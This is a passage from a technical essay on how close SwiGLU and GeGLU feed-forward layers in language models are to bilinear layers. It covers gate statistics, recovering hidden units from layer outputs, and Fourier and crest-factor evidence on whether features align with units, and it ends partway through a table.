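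Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured the upper end of the distribution of gate pre-activations in much smaller SwiGLU models. Only 2.7% of pre-activations exceeded 0.88 in models with 9 million parameters, and 5.0% in models with 30 million.

We can roughly estimate the spread of g from these shares if we assume it is normally distributed. For Llama 7B, 62% of values below 0 and 95% below 1 imply a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.75. For LLaMA-2-7B, we can combine the 70% of gates that are negative with the 70% of activated gates that are smaller than 0.15, although these figures come from different papers. We have only one figure for each small model, so we also have to assume a mean, and zero is the simplest choice.

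| Model | Mean of g | Standard deviation | Remainder relative to bilinear part | Share that no quadratic function matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 4% |
| SwiGLU, 9 million parameters | 0 (assumed) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 8% |
| SwiGLU, 30 million parameters | 0 (assumed) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 10% |
| Llama 7B | −0.23 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 21% |

The fourth column compares the root-mean-square sizes of the two parts of the gate. The ratio table gives the same values for a single pre-activation with |g| between about 0.6 and 1.2. The last column gives the share of a unit's mean square that remains after subtracting the best linear or quadratic function of the input, assuming the unit's value averages zero and is independent of its gate.

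The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption, especially for LLaMA-2-7B, where it implies that fewer than one gate in 10,000 exceeds 1, compared with 5% in the original Llama 7B. A distribution with a sharp peak near zero and long tails would also fit the published figures and seems more plausible. The small models allow a partial check. If their pre-activations were normal with the spreads in the table, gates above 0.88 would contribute 29% and 43% of the total squared size of the activated gates. Ge and colleagues measured 34% and 51%, so either the tails are longer than those of a normal distribution or the mean is below zero.

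The published figures also pool all the units in a layer, so the table may overstate how far the units are from bilinear. If one unit's gate pre-activation is always near −1 and another's is always near 1, the pooled standard deviation is about 1, even though neither varies much. A unit whose gate pre-activation barely varies is nearly linear or nearly bilinear. The average variance within single units can't exceed the pooled variance, and it may be much smaller.

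### How much the open gates contribute

Counting gates gives every unit the same weight, however little it adds to the output. Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the hidden vector's squared size came from units with gates above 0.88. These units accounted for 49% of it in the models with 9 million parameters and 55% in those with 30 million, although they made up only 2.7% and 5.0% of all units. At g = 0.88, the remainder is 41% of the bilinear part, so in the larger models more than half of the hidden vector's squared size comes from units with a ratio at least that high.

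Results from Llama-2-7B support this. When Lee and colleagues set the smallest 70% of its activated gates to zero without retraining, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 0.66 to 0.61. Most of those gates probably had Swish inputs between −0.37 and 0.27, where the function is nearly straight. If so, the units that run closest to bilinear on a token are also the ones the model can most easily do without.

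Newer Llama models seem to depend more on their small gates. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, kept only the 25% of units with the largest activated gates in Llama-3.2-3B, and average accuracy fell from 62.6% to 43.0%. Accuracy fell much less when they kept the units with the largest values instead. A unit with a small gate can still contribute a lot if its value is large, so the nearly straight part of the Swish curve may matter more in this model than in Llama-2-7B. But some of the small activated gates could also belong to units with strongly negative pre-activations, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two cases.

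Replacing Swish with ReLU gives another clue to the size of the gates that matter. Both functions have the same bilinear part, so the swap changes only the remainder, from (g/2)·tanh(g/2) to |g|/2. The change is about 1% of the bilinear part at |g| = 5, but 76% at |g| = 0.5. When Lee and colleagues made the swap without retraining, average accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.35 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.70 to 0.32 in Mistral-7B.

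If only large gates mattered, the swap would have been nearly harmless. These models must therefore rely heavily on gates of small or moderate size, where Swish and ReLU differ most. The result doesn't show that the models are far from bilinear, because the swap would also badly damage a perfectly bilinear layer, where ReLU would add a large remainder that wasn't there before.

### First tokens as a special case

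In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the vector of all gate pre-activations on a token with the vector of gates after Swish, for one early layer in each of six models. They measured the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths. Both measures would be near 1 if all the gates were large and positive. If all the gates were close to zero, the cosine would still be near 1 but the length ratio would be near 0.5, since Swish is then approximately g/2.

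These two measures also determine the size of the remainder. The remainder vector is the vector of activated gates minus half the vector of pre-activations. With cosine c and length ratio ρ, its length relative to the bilinear part is therefore

√(1 − 4cρ + 4ρ²)

| Model | Cosine | Length ratio | Remainder relative to bilinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
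| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The last column is approximate, because Mao and colleagues averaged the cosine and the length ratio over several sequences before reporting them.

LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have large remainders, but for opposite reasons. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest pre-activations are mostly positive, so the remainder adds to the bilinear part. The activated gates stay almost proportional to the pre-activations, and on this token the layer acts much like a bilinear layer with a slope of about 0.79 instead of ½. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest pre-activations are mostly negative, so the remainder cancels the bilinear part. Swish keeps at least half of every positive pre-activation, so positive pre-activations account for at most 4ρ², or 10%, of the squared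 length of the pre-activation vector.

The figures in the table come from the first token of random five-token sequences, not ordinary text, and from the layer where each model produces its "massive activations", a few coordinates with extremely large values. In one Llama-3.2-1B example, one coordinate of the layer's input was 8.8 on the first token, while all the others were below 2 in magnitude. On the other four tokens, that coordinate was between −0.76 and 1.03. An input dominated by one large coordinate pushes many gates far from zero, so the table probably overstates typical gate sizes.

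The first tokens are an example of the local freedom that large gates restore. Mao and colleagues prove that, as the dominant coordinate x grows, the layer's output approaches x² times a fixed vector, and only units with open gates contribute to that vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, one hidden unit supplies almost all of it. In LLaMA-2-7B, two units dominate, and both have output columns that lie almost along the layer's actual output. Because both gates are open and the columns are nearly parallel, these two units are almost as easy to mix as bilinear units, but only on tokens of this kind.

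### Gemma's GELU gates

All these pre-activation measurements come from SwiGLU models, and they don't carry over to Gemma's GeGLU layers. GELU behaves like Swish with β around 1.7, so it reaches the same ratio of remainder to bilinear part at pre-activations about 1.7 times smaller. If Gemma's pre-activations had the spread of 0.75 estimated for Llama 7B, its gates would act like Swish gates with a spread of about 1.3. If their spread were 0.44, its gates would act like those of Llama 7B. Training determines the length of the gate rows, so we can't infer Gemma's actual spread from its use of GELU alone.

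Different models can also have very different distributions. After Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in Falcon 7B and trained it further, 94% of its hidden values were zero, compared with 62% in Llama 7B. This difference is a reason not to apply Llama's figures to Gemma, though Falcon's figure isn't an estimate for Gemma either, because Falcon's feed-forward layers have no value projection.

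The sparse layers of Gemma 3n apply a cutoff before GELU, and part of the answer follows from their formula alone. A unit contributes zero below the cutoff, and above it the gate rises with an initial slope of ½. Shrinking the pre-activations toward zero would make an ordinary GELU unit closer to bilinear, but it doesn't do so for these units. If the cutoff is positive, it switches them off.

A unit in these layers can be close to bilinear only on inputs where its gate is well above the cutoff. Its contribution is then nearly v(g − cutoff), which is a bilinear term plus a linear one if the cutoff is constant. The identity σ(g) − σ(−g) = g also fails for this modified gate, so two units with opposite gates can't combine into an exact bilinear unit.

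### Training without the usual gate

Pearce and colleagues measured how much worse TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model with the Llama design, predicts text without the nonlinearity. They lowered β in its Swish gates from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, which made every gate the linear function g/2, and then trained the model for another 280 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity.

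When models train with a different gate from the start, the gaps are often smaller. Pearce and colleagues also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReLU gates and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The table below lists these and other comparisons, with the increase in loss over a Swish gate in the same setting.

| Gate | Models | Increase in loss | Source |
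|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (bilinear) | Shazeer's 2020 transformers | 0.012 | Shazeer |
| Straight line (bilinear) | TinyStories models | 0.016 | Pearce and colleagues |
| ReLU | TinyStories models | 0.011 | Pearce and colleagues |
| ReLU | 1.5 billion / 3 billion parameters | 0.039 / 0.069 | Lomeli and colleagues |
| Swish, with negative side set to zero | 1.5 billion / 3 billion parameters | 0.029 / 0.059 | Lomeli and colleagues |
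| Swish, with positive side replaced by g | 1.5 billion / 3 billion parameters | 0.002 / 0.006 | Lomeli and colleagues |
| Swish, keeping only the largest 19% of gates | 350 million / 1 billion parameters | 0.017 / 0.015 | Wu and colleagues |
| MemGLU | 9 million / 30 million parameters | −0.006 / 0.004 | Ge and colleagues |

These models differ in size, data and training length, so small differences between rows mean little. In Lomeli and colleagues' experiments, however, the negative side of Swish matters much more than the bend on its positive side. This may be partly because ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a unit whose gate is always negative stops learning. In their model trained with ReLU from the start, many gate rows had shrunk almost to zero. They found no such dead units in a model that used Swish for most of its training. The extra loss with ReLU may therefore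 reflect how hard the gate is to train, as well as which functions it can compute.

MemGLU is the most unusual gate in the table. Ge and colleagues designed it to test whether a gate needs to keep growing for large positive g, as Swish does. It computes

c₀ · tanh(g) / cosh(g)

where c₀ is a constant that makes its typical output at the start of training as large as Swish's. The gate rises from zero to a peak at g = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, with the opposite sign for negative g. Over three pairs of training runs at each size, it was slightly better than Swish with 9 million parameters and slightly worse with 30 million.

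MemGLU's gate is nearly linear near zero, so a layer with small enough pre-activations would again be almost bilinear. Like a bilinear layer, a MemGLU layer also gives the same output for x and −x, whatever the size of x, because the gate and the value both change sign when x does. In a SwiGLU layer, only the bilinear part has this symmetry, and the remainder changes sign. At these small scales, then, a model can match SwiGLU's loss without any counterpart to the sign-changing part that Swish adds.

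Because of the symmetry, reversing the signs of a MemGLU unit's gate row and value row together doesn't change its output, which isn't true of a SwiGLU unit. MemGLU's gate is still strongly nonlinear once |g| approaches 0.88, so MemGLU isn't bilinear even though it matches SwiGLU's loss.

### Why a small loss gap doesn't show that a layer was nearly bilinear

TinyLlama's weights changed during the conversion, so the final loss shows how well a bilinear model can do when it starts from the original weights. It doesn't establish that the original gates were already almost linear, because the original layers could have computed something quite different.

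A small drop in accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the original gate was close to its replacement. Mirzadeh and colleagues retrained Llama 7B with ReLU gates, and average accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 67.1%. If a small drop meant that the two gates were close, Swish would have to be close to both ReLU and the straight line g/2 at the pre-activations that matter. It can't be close to both on the same inputs, because the line has no remainder and ReLU's remainder is as large as its bilinear part at every g.

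Changes that a model can learn to accommodate may also do far more damage when its weights stay fixed:

| Change | Weights fixed | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Swish with ReLU | accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.35 (Llama-2-7B) | accuracy falls from 68.4% to 67.1% (Llama 7B) |
| Keep only the 15% of units with the largest gates | accuracy falls from 62.6% to 37.5% (Llama-3.2-3B) | accuracy falls from 62.6% to 61.2% (same model) |
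| Remove the gate's growth for large positive g | loss rises by 0.12 (30 million parameters) | loss rises by 0.004 (MemGLU, trained from scratch) |

The ReLU row and the last row don't isolate the effect of training exactly. The ReLU row compares two generations of Llama on different sets of benchmarks, and the last row compares a cap on the positive side of trained Swish gates with a gate of a different shape. The middle row comes from a single model and set of benchmarks, and the contrast is large in every row.

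Some experiments also show that training can change how a model uses its gates. In Llama-3.2-3B with its weights fixed, the size of a unit's value predicted whether the model needed the unit much better than its gate did. Yin and Li then trained the model while keeping only 15% of its units on each token. After about 2.5 billion tokens, choosing units by their gates gave better accuracy than choosing by their values, and the difference reached 1.5 percentage points by 10 billion tokens.

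MemGLU models also use their gates differently from SwiGLU models. At 30 million parameters, hidden units with gates above 0.88 contribute only 8.6% of the hidden vector's squared norm in MemGLU, compared with 55% in SwiGLU, although the two models have almost the same loss.

Gradually lowering β, as in the TinyLlama experiment, leaves even more room for the weights to adapt. Scaling up the gate rows and scaling down the output columns can compensate for a smaller β. At β = 0.5, doubling every gate row and halving every output column restores the original layer exactly.

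At β = 0.1 the gate rows would have to be ten times as long, and at β = 0 no finite length is enough. The model therefore loses the nonlinearity when β reaches 0, but its weights can adjust as β falls.

The TinyLlama result is still some evidence that SwiGLU layers are easy to convert to bilinear ones. The conversion took 400 million tokens, while Mirzadeh and colleagues used 30 billion to adapt Llama 7B to ReLU. More training might also have narrowed the remaining gap of 0.05, which is about three times the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU models trained from scratch on TinyStories.

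A direct test would keep the weights fixed, replace each unit's gate with the straight line that fits it best, and measure how much the layer's output changes on ordinary text. Belrose and Rigg's close quadratic fit came from a digit classifier without gates, so it doesn't show how close these layers are to bilinear. For the Llama models, the rough estimates above suggest that quadratic functions would miss between 4% and 21% of a typical unit's mean square. The error for a whole layer could be larger, because its largest contributions may come from the long tails that the normal distribution leaves out.

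## Can a trained layer's hidden units be recovered from its function alone?

If a layer has a fixed basis, its inputs and outputs determine its hidden units, apart from their order and the free scale of each value row. We can test this on a trained layer by reconstructing its weights from its responses to chosen inputs and comparing the result with the stored weights. If many sets of units computed the same function, the reconstruction could match every output and still have gate rows that differ from the stored ones.

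Such a test is useful because the earlier derivations assume exact outputs and exclude special arrangements, such as opposite gates, that training might favour.

Shi and Fu carried out this recovery in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They study model theft and build on Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), who recovered the weights of ungated networks with activations such as GELU and Swish. Shi and Fu could feed any vector into a single feed-forward layer and read the full output. They knew the activation function and the number of hidden units, but used the stored weights only to judge the result. The method doesn't work on deployed models as it stands, because companies that sell access to a model don't give users this kind of access to single layers.

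### What curvature reveals

The method starts from the layer's curvature, meaning the second derivatives of its output with respect to the input. For one unit with gate pre-activation g and value v, these are

p · [σ″(g)·v·wwᵀ + σ′(g)·(wuᵀ + uwᵀ)]

In a bilinear layer σ″ is zero, which leaves only the mixed matrix wuᵀ + uwᵀ. Swapping w and u doesn't change that matrix, so we can't tell from it which row is the gate. With Swish or GELU, there is also a wwᵀ term for the gate row w, but no uuᵀ term for the value row u, because the layer is linear in the value.

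Ungated networks are simpler. With one hidden layer, their curvature consists only of matrices of the form wwᵀ, one for each unit. This makes the weights uniquely identifiable, according to *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019).

In a gated layer, curvature suggests the directions of the gate rows. Comparing the layer's responses at x and −x then separates the bilinear part from the remainder, so we can work out each gate row's length, sign, and coupling C = p uᵀ.

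### Results on trained layers

Shi and Fu first ran the layers in FP64 arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The error in the table is the difference between the reconstructed and true outputs on new random inputs, relative to the size of the true output.

| Layer | Hidden units | Input coordinates | Output coordinates | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers (SwiGLU) | 3,072 | all 1,024 | 128 of 1,024 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
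| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 2 (SwiGLU) | 8,192 | 256 of 2,048 | 128 of 2,048 | 0.0020 |
| Gemma-3-1B, layer 2 (GeGLU) | 6,912 | all 1,152 | all 1,152 | 0.0049 |

The recovered weights also agreed with the stored ones. In the Llama layer, all 8,192 gate directions matched stored ones with a cosine of at least 0.99993. Every gate row had the right sign, and its length was typically off by 0.6%. In the Qwen layers, 84–97% of the entries in each weight matrix were within one rounding step of the stored value. For Gemma the figure was about 90%, counting only entries that were at least 5% of the largest in their row. Gemma's worst output error was 5.6%, so that reconstruction was good but not exact.

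The Llama result is particularly informative because multiplication alone could not have fixed the units there. With 256 inputs and 128 outputs, the symmetric tensor S that describes a bilinear layer has about 4.2 million independent entries. The 8,192 units have about 5.2 million free weights, even after allowing for rescaling. With linear gates and typical weights, the units could therefore vary in at least a million independent ways without changing the function, and nobody could have told which version was the original. The Swish gate removed that freedom. (The complete Llama layer is different. Its S would have 4.3 billion entries for 50 million free weights, so the multiplication might fix the units without help.)

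Comparing individual weights also requires the scale of each value row, which the layer's outputs do not determine. Shi and Fu inferred it from the storage format. These models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only certain numbers, and at the right scale the recovered weights lie closest to those numbers. Doubling a value row and halving its output column generally gives weights that BF16 can also represent, so factors of two remained ambiguous, as did the common sign. Shi and Fu used the stored weights to set both before making the comparison.

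### False candidates in the search

Shi and Fu have no proof that their search can return only true gate directions. It looks for vectors q whose matrix qqᵀ fits the layer's curvature, and other vectors can fit too. Suppose unit 1 has gate row w₁ and value row w₂, and w₂ is also the gate row of unit 2. The matrices available from curvature then include w₁w₁ᵀ, w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ and w₂w₂ᵀ. For any number t,

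w₁w₁ᵀ + t(w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ) + t²w₂w₂ᵀ = (w₁ + tw₂)(w₁ + tw₂)ᵀ

so every mixture of the two gate rows passes for a gate direction. The layer's function still determines its gate rows, by the earlier argument from poles. The ambiguity comes from using curvature matrices without the rest of the function.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a rank condition on the curvature matrices under which the true gate directions are the only candidates. The example violates this condition, and the paper doesn't establish that trained layers satisfy it. For the Llama layer, the comparison with the stored weights is better evidence, since a false candidate would have left some gate row without a close match.

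### Why very small gates hide their length

Let the gate row be w = cq, where c is its length and q is a vector of length 1. The remainder of Swish is about g²/4 near zero, so a unit with small pre-activations contributes approximately ¼ (q·x)² · (c²C)x to the remainder. Doubling the gate row and dividing the coupling C by four leaves this expression unchanged.

For example, take a unit with c = 0.1 and a second one with c = 0.2 and an output column a quarter as long. Both have a value of 1. In multiples of the first unit's output column, they contribute:

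| q·x | Part | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2, output column quartered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | remainder | 0.00250 | 0.00249 |
| 1 | bilinear part | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 30 | remainder | 1.36 | 0.75 |

At q·x = 1, the remainders differ by 0.25%, which is less than BF16's rounding error, which can reach 0.4%. At q·x = 30, the second unit's gate is almost saturated, and the difference is obvious.

The bilinear parts differ by a factor of two at every input size, so small inputs contain the missing information. But the bilinear part is a sum over all units, so we can use it only after finding every direction q and every product B = c²C. It then equals ½ Σ (±1/c)(q·x)(Bx), where only the factors ±1/c are unknown. These factors are unique if the functions (q·x)(Bx) are linearly independent. Shi and Fu used the bilinear part only for the signs and got the lengths from larger inputs.

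### Recovery from rounded outputs

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic. Shi and Fu repeated the test on four layers in lower-precision formats, using 192 input coordinates:

| Layer | Arithmetic | Median output error | Worst gate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, layer 0 | BF16 | 4.6% | 0.05 |
| Kshana-170M, layer 0 | FP16 | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| AMD-Llama-135M, layer 0 | TF32 | 0.9% | 0.26 |
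| T5-v1.1-small, layer 0 (GeGLU) | FP32 | 0.3% | 0.998 |

The median gate cosine was above 0.9999 in every case, so the method recovered at least half of the gate directions almost perfectly. But unrelated directions in 192 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.07, so a worst match of 0.05 means the method missed at least one unit. The published median and minimum don't show how many it missed.

The output error doesn't settle this either. If all 3,072 Qwen units contributed equally and independently, leaving out one would cause an error of 1.8%, and leaving out seven would cause an error of 4.8%. A reconstruction with an error of 4.6% could therefore lack several of the original units, or more if the missing units contribute little.

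Rounding error could explain these failures, so they don't show that the missing units had equally good replacements. Estimating curvature means subtracting nearly equal outputs, which magnifies rounding errors. When Shi and Fu computed a Qwen layer in FP64 and rounded only its output to FP32, the median error rose from 0.08% to 0.8%, although rounding to FP32 changes a number by less than one part in ten million.

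Zheng and colleagues avoided much of this by fitting a larger SwiGLU network to the outputs and computing curvature from the fitted network. They also had less access, seeing only the output of a complete transformer block, including its attention layer. In BF16, the worst error for any single SwiGLU unit was between 0.6% and 2.8%, depending on block size, so 16-bit rounding alone doesn't make it impossible to recover all the units. However, their blocks had random weights and at most 1,024 hidden units. Random gate rows are rarely similar, whereas the Qwen layer contains groups of similar gates, which are harder to tell apart.

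### Fixed in principle and detectable in practice

Uniqueness theorems apply to networks whose outputs agree exactly. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that, under a certain condition, two such ReLU networks have the same weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of their hidden units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves a similar result.

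Predicting a layer's outputs almost perfectly is much weaker evidence about its weights than predicting them exactly. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that two ungated networks can compute nearly the same function even when no weights that produce one function are close to any weights that produce the other. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) identifies redundant and opposite weight directions as two of the causes in ReLU networks. Nearly equal and nearly opposite gates cause a similar problem in SwiGLU.

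We can estimate when a different choice of units would disappear in rounding. Suppose the two units from the earlier example, Swish(x₁)·x₁ + Swish(x₂)·x₂, belong to a layer of 3,072 units and account for 2/3,072 of its mean squared output. Rotating them by 45 degrees then has these effects:

| Standard deviation of g | Change in the pair's output | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
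| 0.1 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.1% |

Rounding the output to BF16 typically changes it by about 0.15%. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the rotation changes the output much less than rounding does, although the function still determines the units exactly. At 0.5, within the range estimated for Llama models, the rotation changes the output several times as much as rounding does. The boundary between these cases isn't sharp, because comparing many outputs can average out much of the rounding error. The boundary also applies only to units with similar output columns.

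Shi and Fu could choose their inputs to avoid the difficult range. In the high-precision SwiGLU tests, the input coordinates had standard deviations of about 0.04, 4 and 30. If a gate row has length 1, its pre-activation g has the same standard deviations. The remainder is 2% of the bilinear part at |g| = 0.04 and 96% at |g| = 4, and the gate is fully saturated at |g| = 30.

A trained layer doesn't receive such a range of inputs, because the normalization step before it gives every input nearly the same length, apart from a learned scale for each coordinate. Zheng and colleagues worked within that limit. Their random gate rows gave pre-activations a standard deviation of at most about 1, so recovery doesn't require enormous gate pre-activations. But the researchers could still choose any direction for the layer's input and make it shorter than ordinary text would.

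Text might never move some gates far enough to identify their units. For example, a nearly bilinear unit's gate might stay close to 2 on everything the model reads. A researcher who can choose any input can close the gate and see the curve in between, but one who has only the layer's inputs and outputs on text cannot. Shi and Fu checked their reconstructions on normally distributed random inputs, so their results show that trained layers have identifiable units over a wide range of inputs, but not that ordinary text is enough to find them.

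## Do trained networks place their features on the hidden units?

Shi and Fu could recover a trained layer's hidden units from its function, but a recovered unit need not represent anything simple. Training determines whether features lie on single units of the fixed basis.

### Why training might align features, and why it might not

When bilinear units share an output column, rotating them leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is the same for the original and rotated units. With Swish gates, the rotation changes the output. One arrangement will then usually fit the data better than the other, so training can push the network toward particular units.

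The hidden units affect the loss only through the layer's output, where the output projection sums their contributions. A quantity spread over ten units reaches the residual stream just as well as one carried by a single unit. The best-fitting arrangement may therefore have units that look to us like mixtures of features.

Some quantities don't fit on one unit at all. Suppose a bilinear layer receives cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b, and must compute

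cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Two units can each compute one of the two products, and the output projection can subtract one from the other. A single bilinear unit can't compute this difference, because the symmetric matrix of the difference has rank 4 and that of a bilinear unit has rank at most 2. The layer therefore has to represent the difference with a combination of units, however well it is trained.

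### Addition modulo 113

Small transformers use waves like these when they learn modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Earlier work on ordinary feed-forward layers found hidden units that each respond to one frequency, so frequencies are natural candidates for features.

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) compared ordinary and gated layers in one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained each design on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using five random seeds. The ordinary layers had 512 hidden units and the gated layers 340, which kept the parameter counts about equal.

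Their main measure is Fourier concentration. For each unit, they average the activation over all pairs with the same sum, which gives a curve with 113 points. The concentration is the share of the curve's power at its strongest frequency. A unit that responds to one frequency should score 1, but no published value exceeds 0.49, probably because a standard Fourier transform lists every wave twice, as a positive and a negative frequency with half the power each. The maximum would then be 0.5, and pure noise would score about 0.04.

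Smithline and Mascioli also scored the principal components, the directions in hidden space along which the activations vary most. Some of their networks used a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to one of four smaller feed-forward layers.

| Layer | Average over units | First principal component | Average over first six components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
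| Gated | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, four experts | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Gated, four experts | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The gated units scored half as high as the ordinary ones, but their principal components scored slightly higher. The paper concludes that gating "rotates" the Fourier structure out of the units but keeps it in a small subspace.

The gap between 0.34 and 0.17 is only about two standard errors because the scores vary so much between seeds. One ordinary network scored 0.09, while the other four averaged about 0.40. The paper reports about 100% accuracy for all the designs, but its appendix gives an average of 67% for ordinary layers with GELU, and only three of the five ordinary networks solved the task. The average of 0.34 therefore probably includes networks that hadn't learned modular addition, and excluding them would probably widen the gap. The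 comparison is clearer for the mixture-of-experts networks, where every ordinary network solved the task and the scores were 0.48 and 0.16.

The difference in width probably isn't the cause either. On a second task, adding 7 to a three-digit number, an ordinary layer scored 0.44 with 256 units and 0.45 with 128, while a gated layer with 128 units scored 0.07. The ordinary layers also had bias terms, which the gated ones lacked. That should matter little for modular addition. The network gives its answer at the equals sign, whose fixed embedding adds a constant to the layer's input, and the gate and value rows can use that constant as a bias.

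Swish and GELU gave almost the same result. The units averaged 0.17 with either gate, and the first principal component scored 0.48 with Swish and 0.49 with GELU. The gate's curvature may still matter, since a network can compensate for a weaker curve by learning longer gate rows.

Smithline and Mascioli didn't train a purely bilinear layer, so they can't separate the effect of multiplication from that of Swish or GELU. But in one gated layer they report a concentration of 0.36 for the gates, 0.37 for the values and 0.22 for their products, and they infer that multiplication lowers concentration.

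The figure for the values is hard to interpret, however. If attention gave fixed weights to the two numbers, each value would be a function of a plus a function of b, and its average over all pairs with the same sum would be constant, with no waves. Any waves in the values must therefore come from changes in the attention weights. They could be a tiny part of the values' activity, because concentration does not depend on the size of the signal.

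The experiment is still good evidence that a nonlinear gate doesn't guarantee aligned features. These layers have a fixed basis for almost all weights, yet most of their units aren't tuned to one frequency. But the units of a bilinear layer might score even lower, in which case Swish and GELU would improve alignment but still leave it low.

### Does gating rotate the structure?

If gating only rotated the structure, the gated layer would contain the same clean waves as an ordinary one, and each unit would be a mixture of them. The high scores of the principal components are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Rotating the hidden vector changes the units but not the activity along each principal component, so we can't use these scores to determine whether the units are aligned.

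The task itself also makes clean principal components more likely. If the similarity between the layer's average responses to two sums depends only on how far apart the sums are on the circle, the principal components of those responses are pure waves, whatever the individual units look like.

The average over units raises a different problem, because it counts weak and strong units equally, while strong units dominate the principal components. In the gated networks, three components explained 96.5% of the variance. If every unit were a random mixture of three pure waves with different frequencies, the average score would be about 0.35 on a scale that ends at 0.5. The measured average was 0.17, so many units probably contain something else, and they must be weak to add so little to the total variance. (This assumes that the same three components also dominate the activity that depends on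 the sum.)

These networks used strong weight decay, which tends to shrink weights that the network doesn't need. A few strong units might therefore carry fairly clean waves while many weak ones lower the average. Weighting each unit's score by its variance would show whether this explains the result.

Smithline and Mascioli also looked for waves in the weights. They built the tensor Σ p ⊗ w ⊗ u, which describes the layer with its activation function removed, and extracted its ten strongest patterns. These scored 0.38 on average, against 0.07 for the activations of single units in the same networks. They don't explain why the 0.07 is lower than their main figure of 0.17. The bilinear part of the layer evidently contains waves. To find out whether single units contain them too, one would have to score each unit's own matrix w uᵀ the same way.

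A more direct test of alignment would be to rotate the hidden vectors at random and recompute the average concentration. If the average were higher for the original units than for the rotated directions, the layer would be partly aligned despite its low average.

### Hidden units and rotated directions in language models

Researchers who compress language models have made this kind of comparison for activation size. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the hidden activations just before the output projection, without changing the model's function. Each new coordinate is a sum of all the hidden units, with weights that are equal in size but may differ in sign.

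Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) measured the crest factor of hidden vectors before and after such rotations in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. The crest factor is a vector's largest coordinate divided by the root mean square of all its coordinates. A normally distributed vector of this length would have a crest factor between 3.6 and 4.0.

| Model | Hidden units | Rotated directions |
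|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.2 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.3 | 3.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 3.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47.2 | 3.65 |

Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 hidden units per layer, so a crest factor of 47.2 means that one unit accounts for about 24% of the hidden vector's squared length, compared with 0.14% for the largest rotated coordinate. Across the models, 93% to 98% of the hidden units were smaller than one fourteenth of the largest unit on the same token. After a full rotation, only about a fifth of the coordinates were that small.

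Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, ranged from 222 to 1,138 across the units and fell to about zero after a full rotation. These measurements come from lists of random tokens that the model had to memorize, so the exact values may differ on ordinary text.

The hidden vectors are much sparser in the stored units than in random directions. But the normal distribution of the rotated coordinates is weak evidence about the model, because each coordinate sums thousands of units with mixed signs. Such sums tend towards a normal distribution whatever made the original vector sparse.

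The crest factor also depends on the arbitrary scale of each value row, so a fairer measure would multiply each activation by the length of its output column.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out too. In the models measured here, the inputs to the feed-forward layers, which come from that stream, had crest factors between 7.5 and 21.6. The hidden units had a higher crest factor than these inputs in every model, so the feed-forward layer seems to raise it. The increase could come from the gate's nonlinearity, the multiplication or training.

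### Multiplication alone produces heavy tails

If X and Y are independent standard normal variables, their product has mean zero and

E[(XY)²] = E[X²]·E[Y²] = 1

E[(XY)⁴] = E[X⁴]·E[Y⁴] = 3 · 3 = 9

The kurtosis of the product is therefore 9, compared with 3 for a normal and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Most products are small because one small factor is enough to make the product small, while the largest products require both factors to be large.

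A bilinear layer with random weights would therefore produce sparse hidden vectors. We can calculate how much a nonlinear gate adds, assuming that the gate pre-activations and the values are normal and independent:

| Gate | Standard deviation of g | Kurtosis of the hidden products |
|---|---|---|
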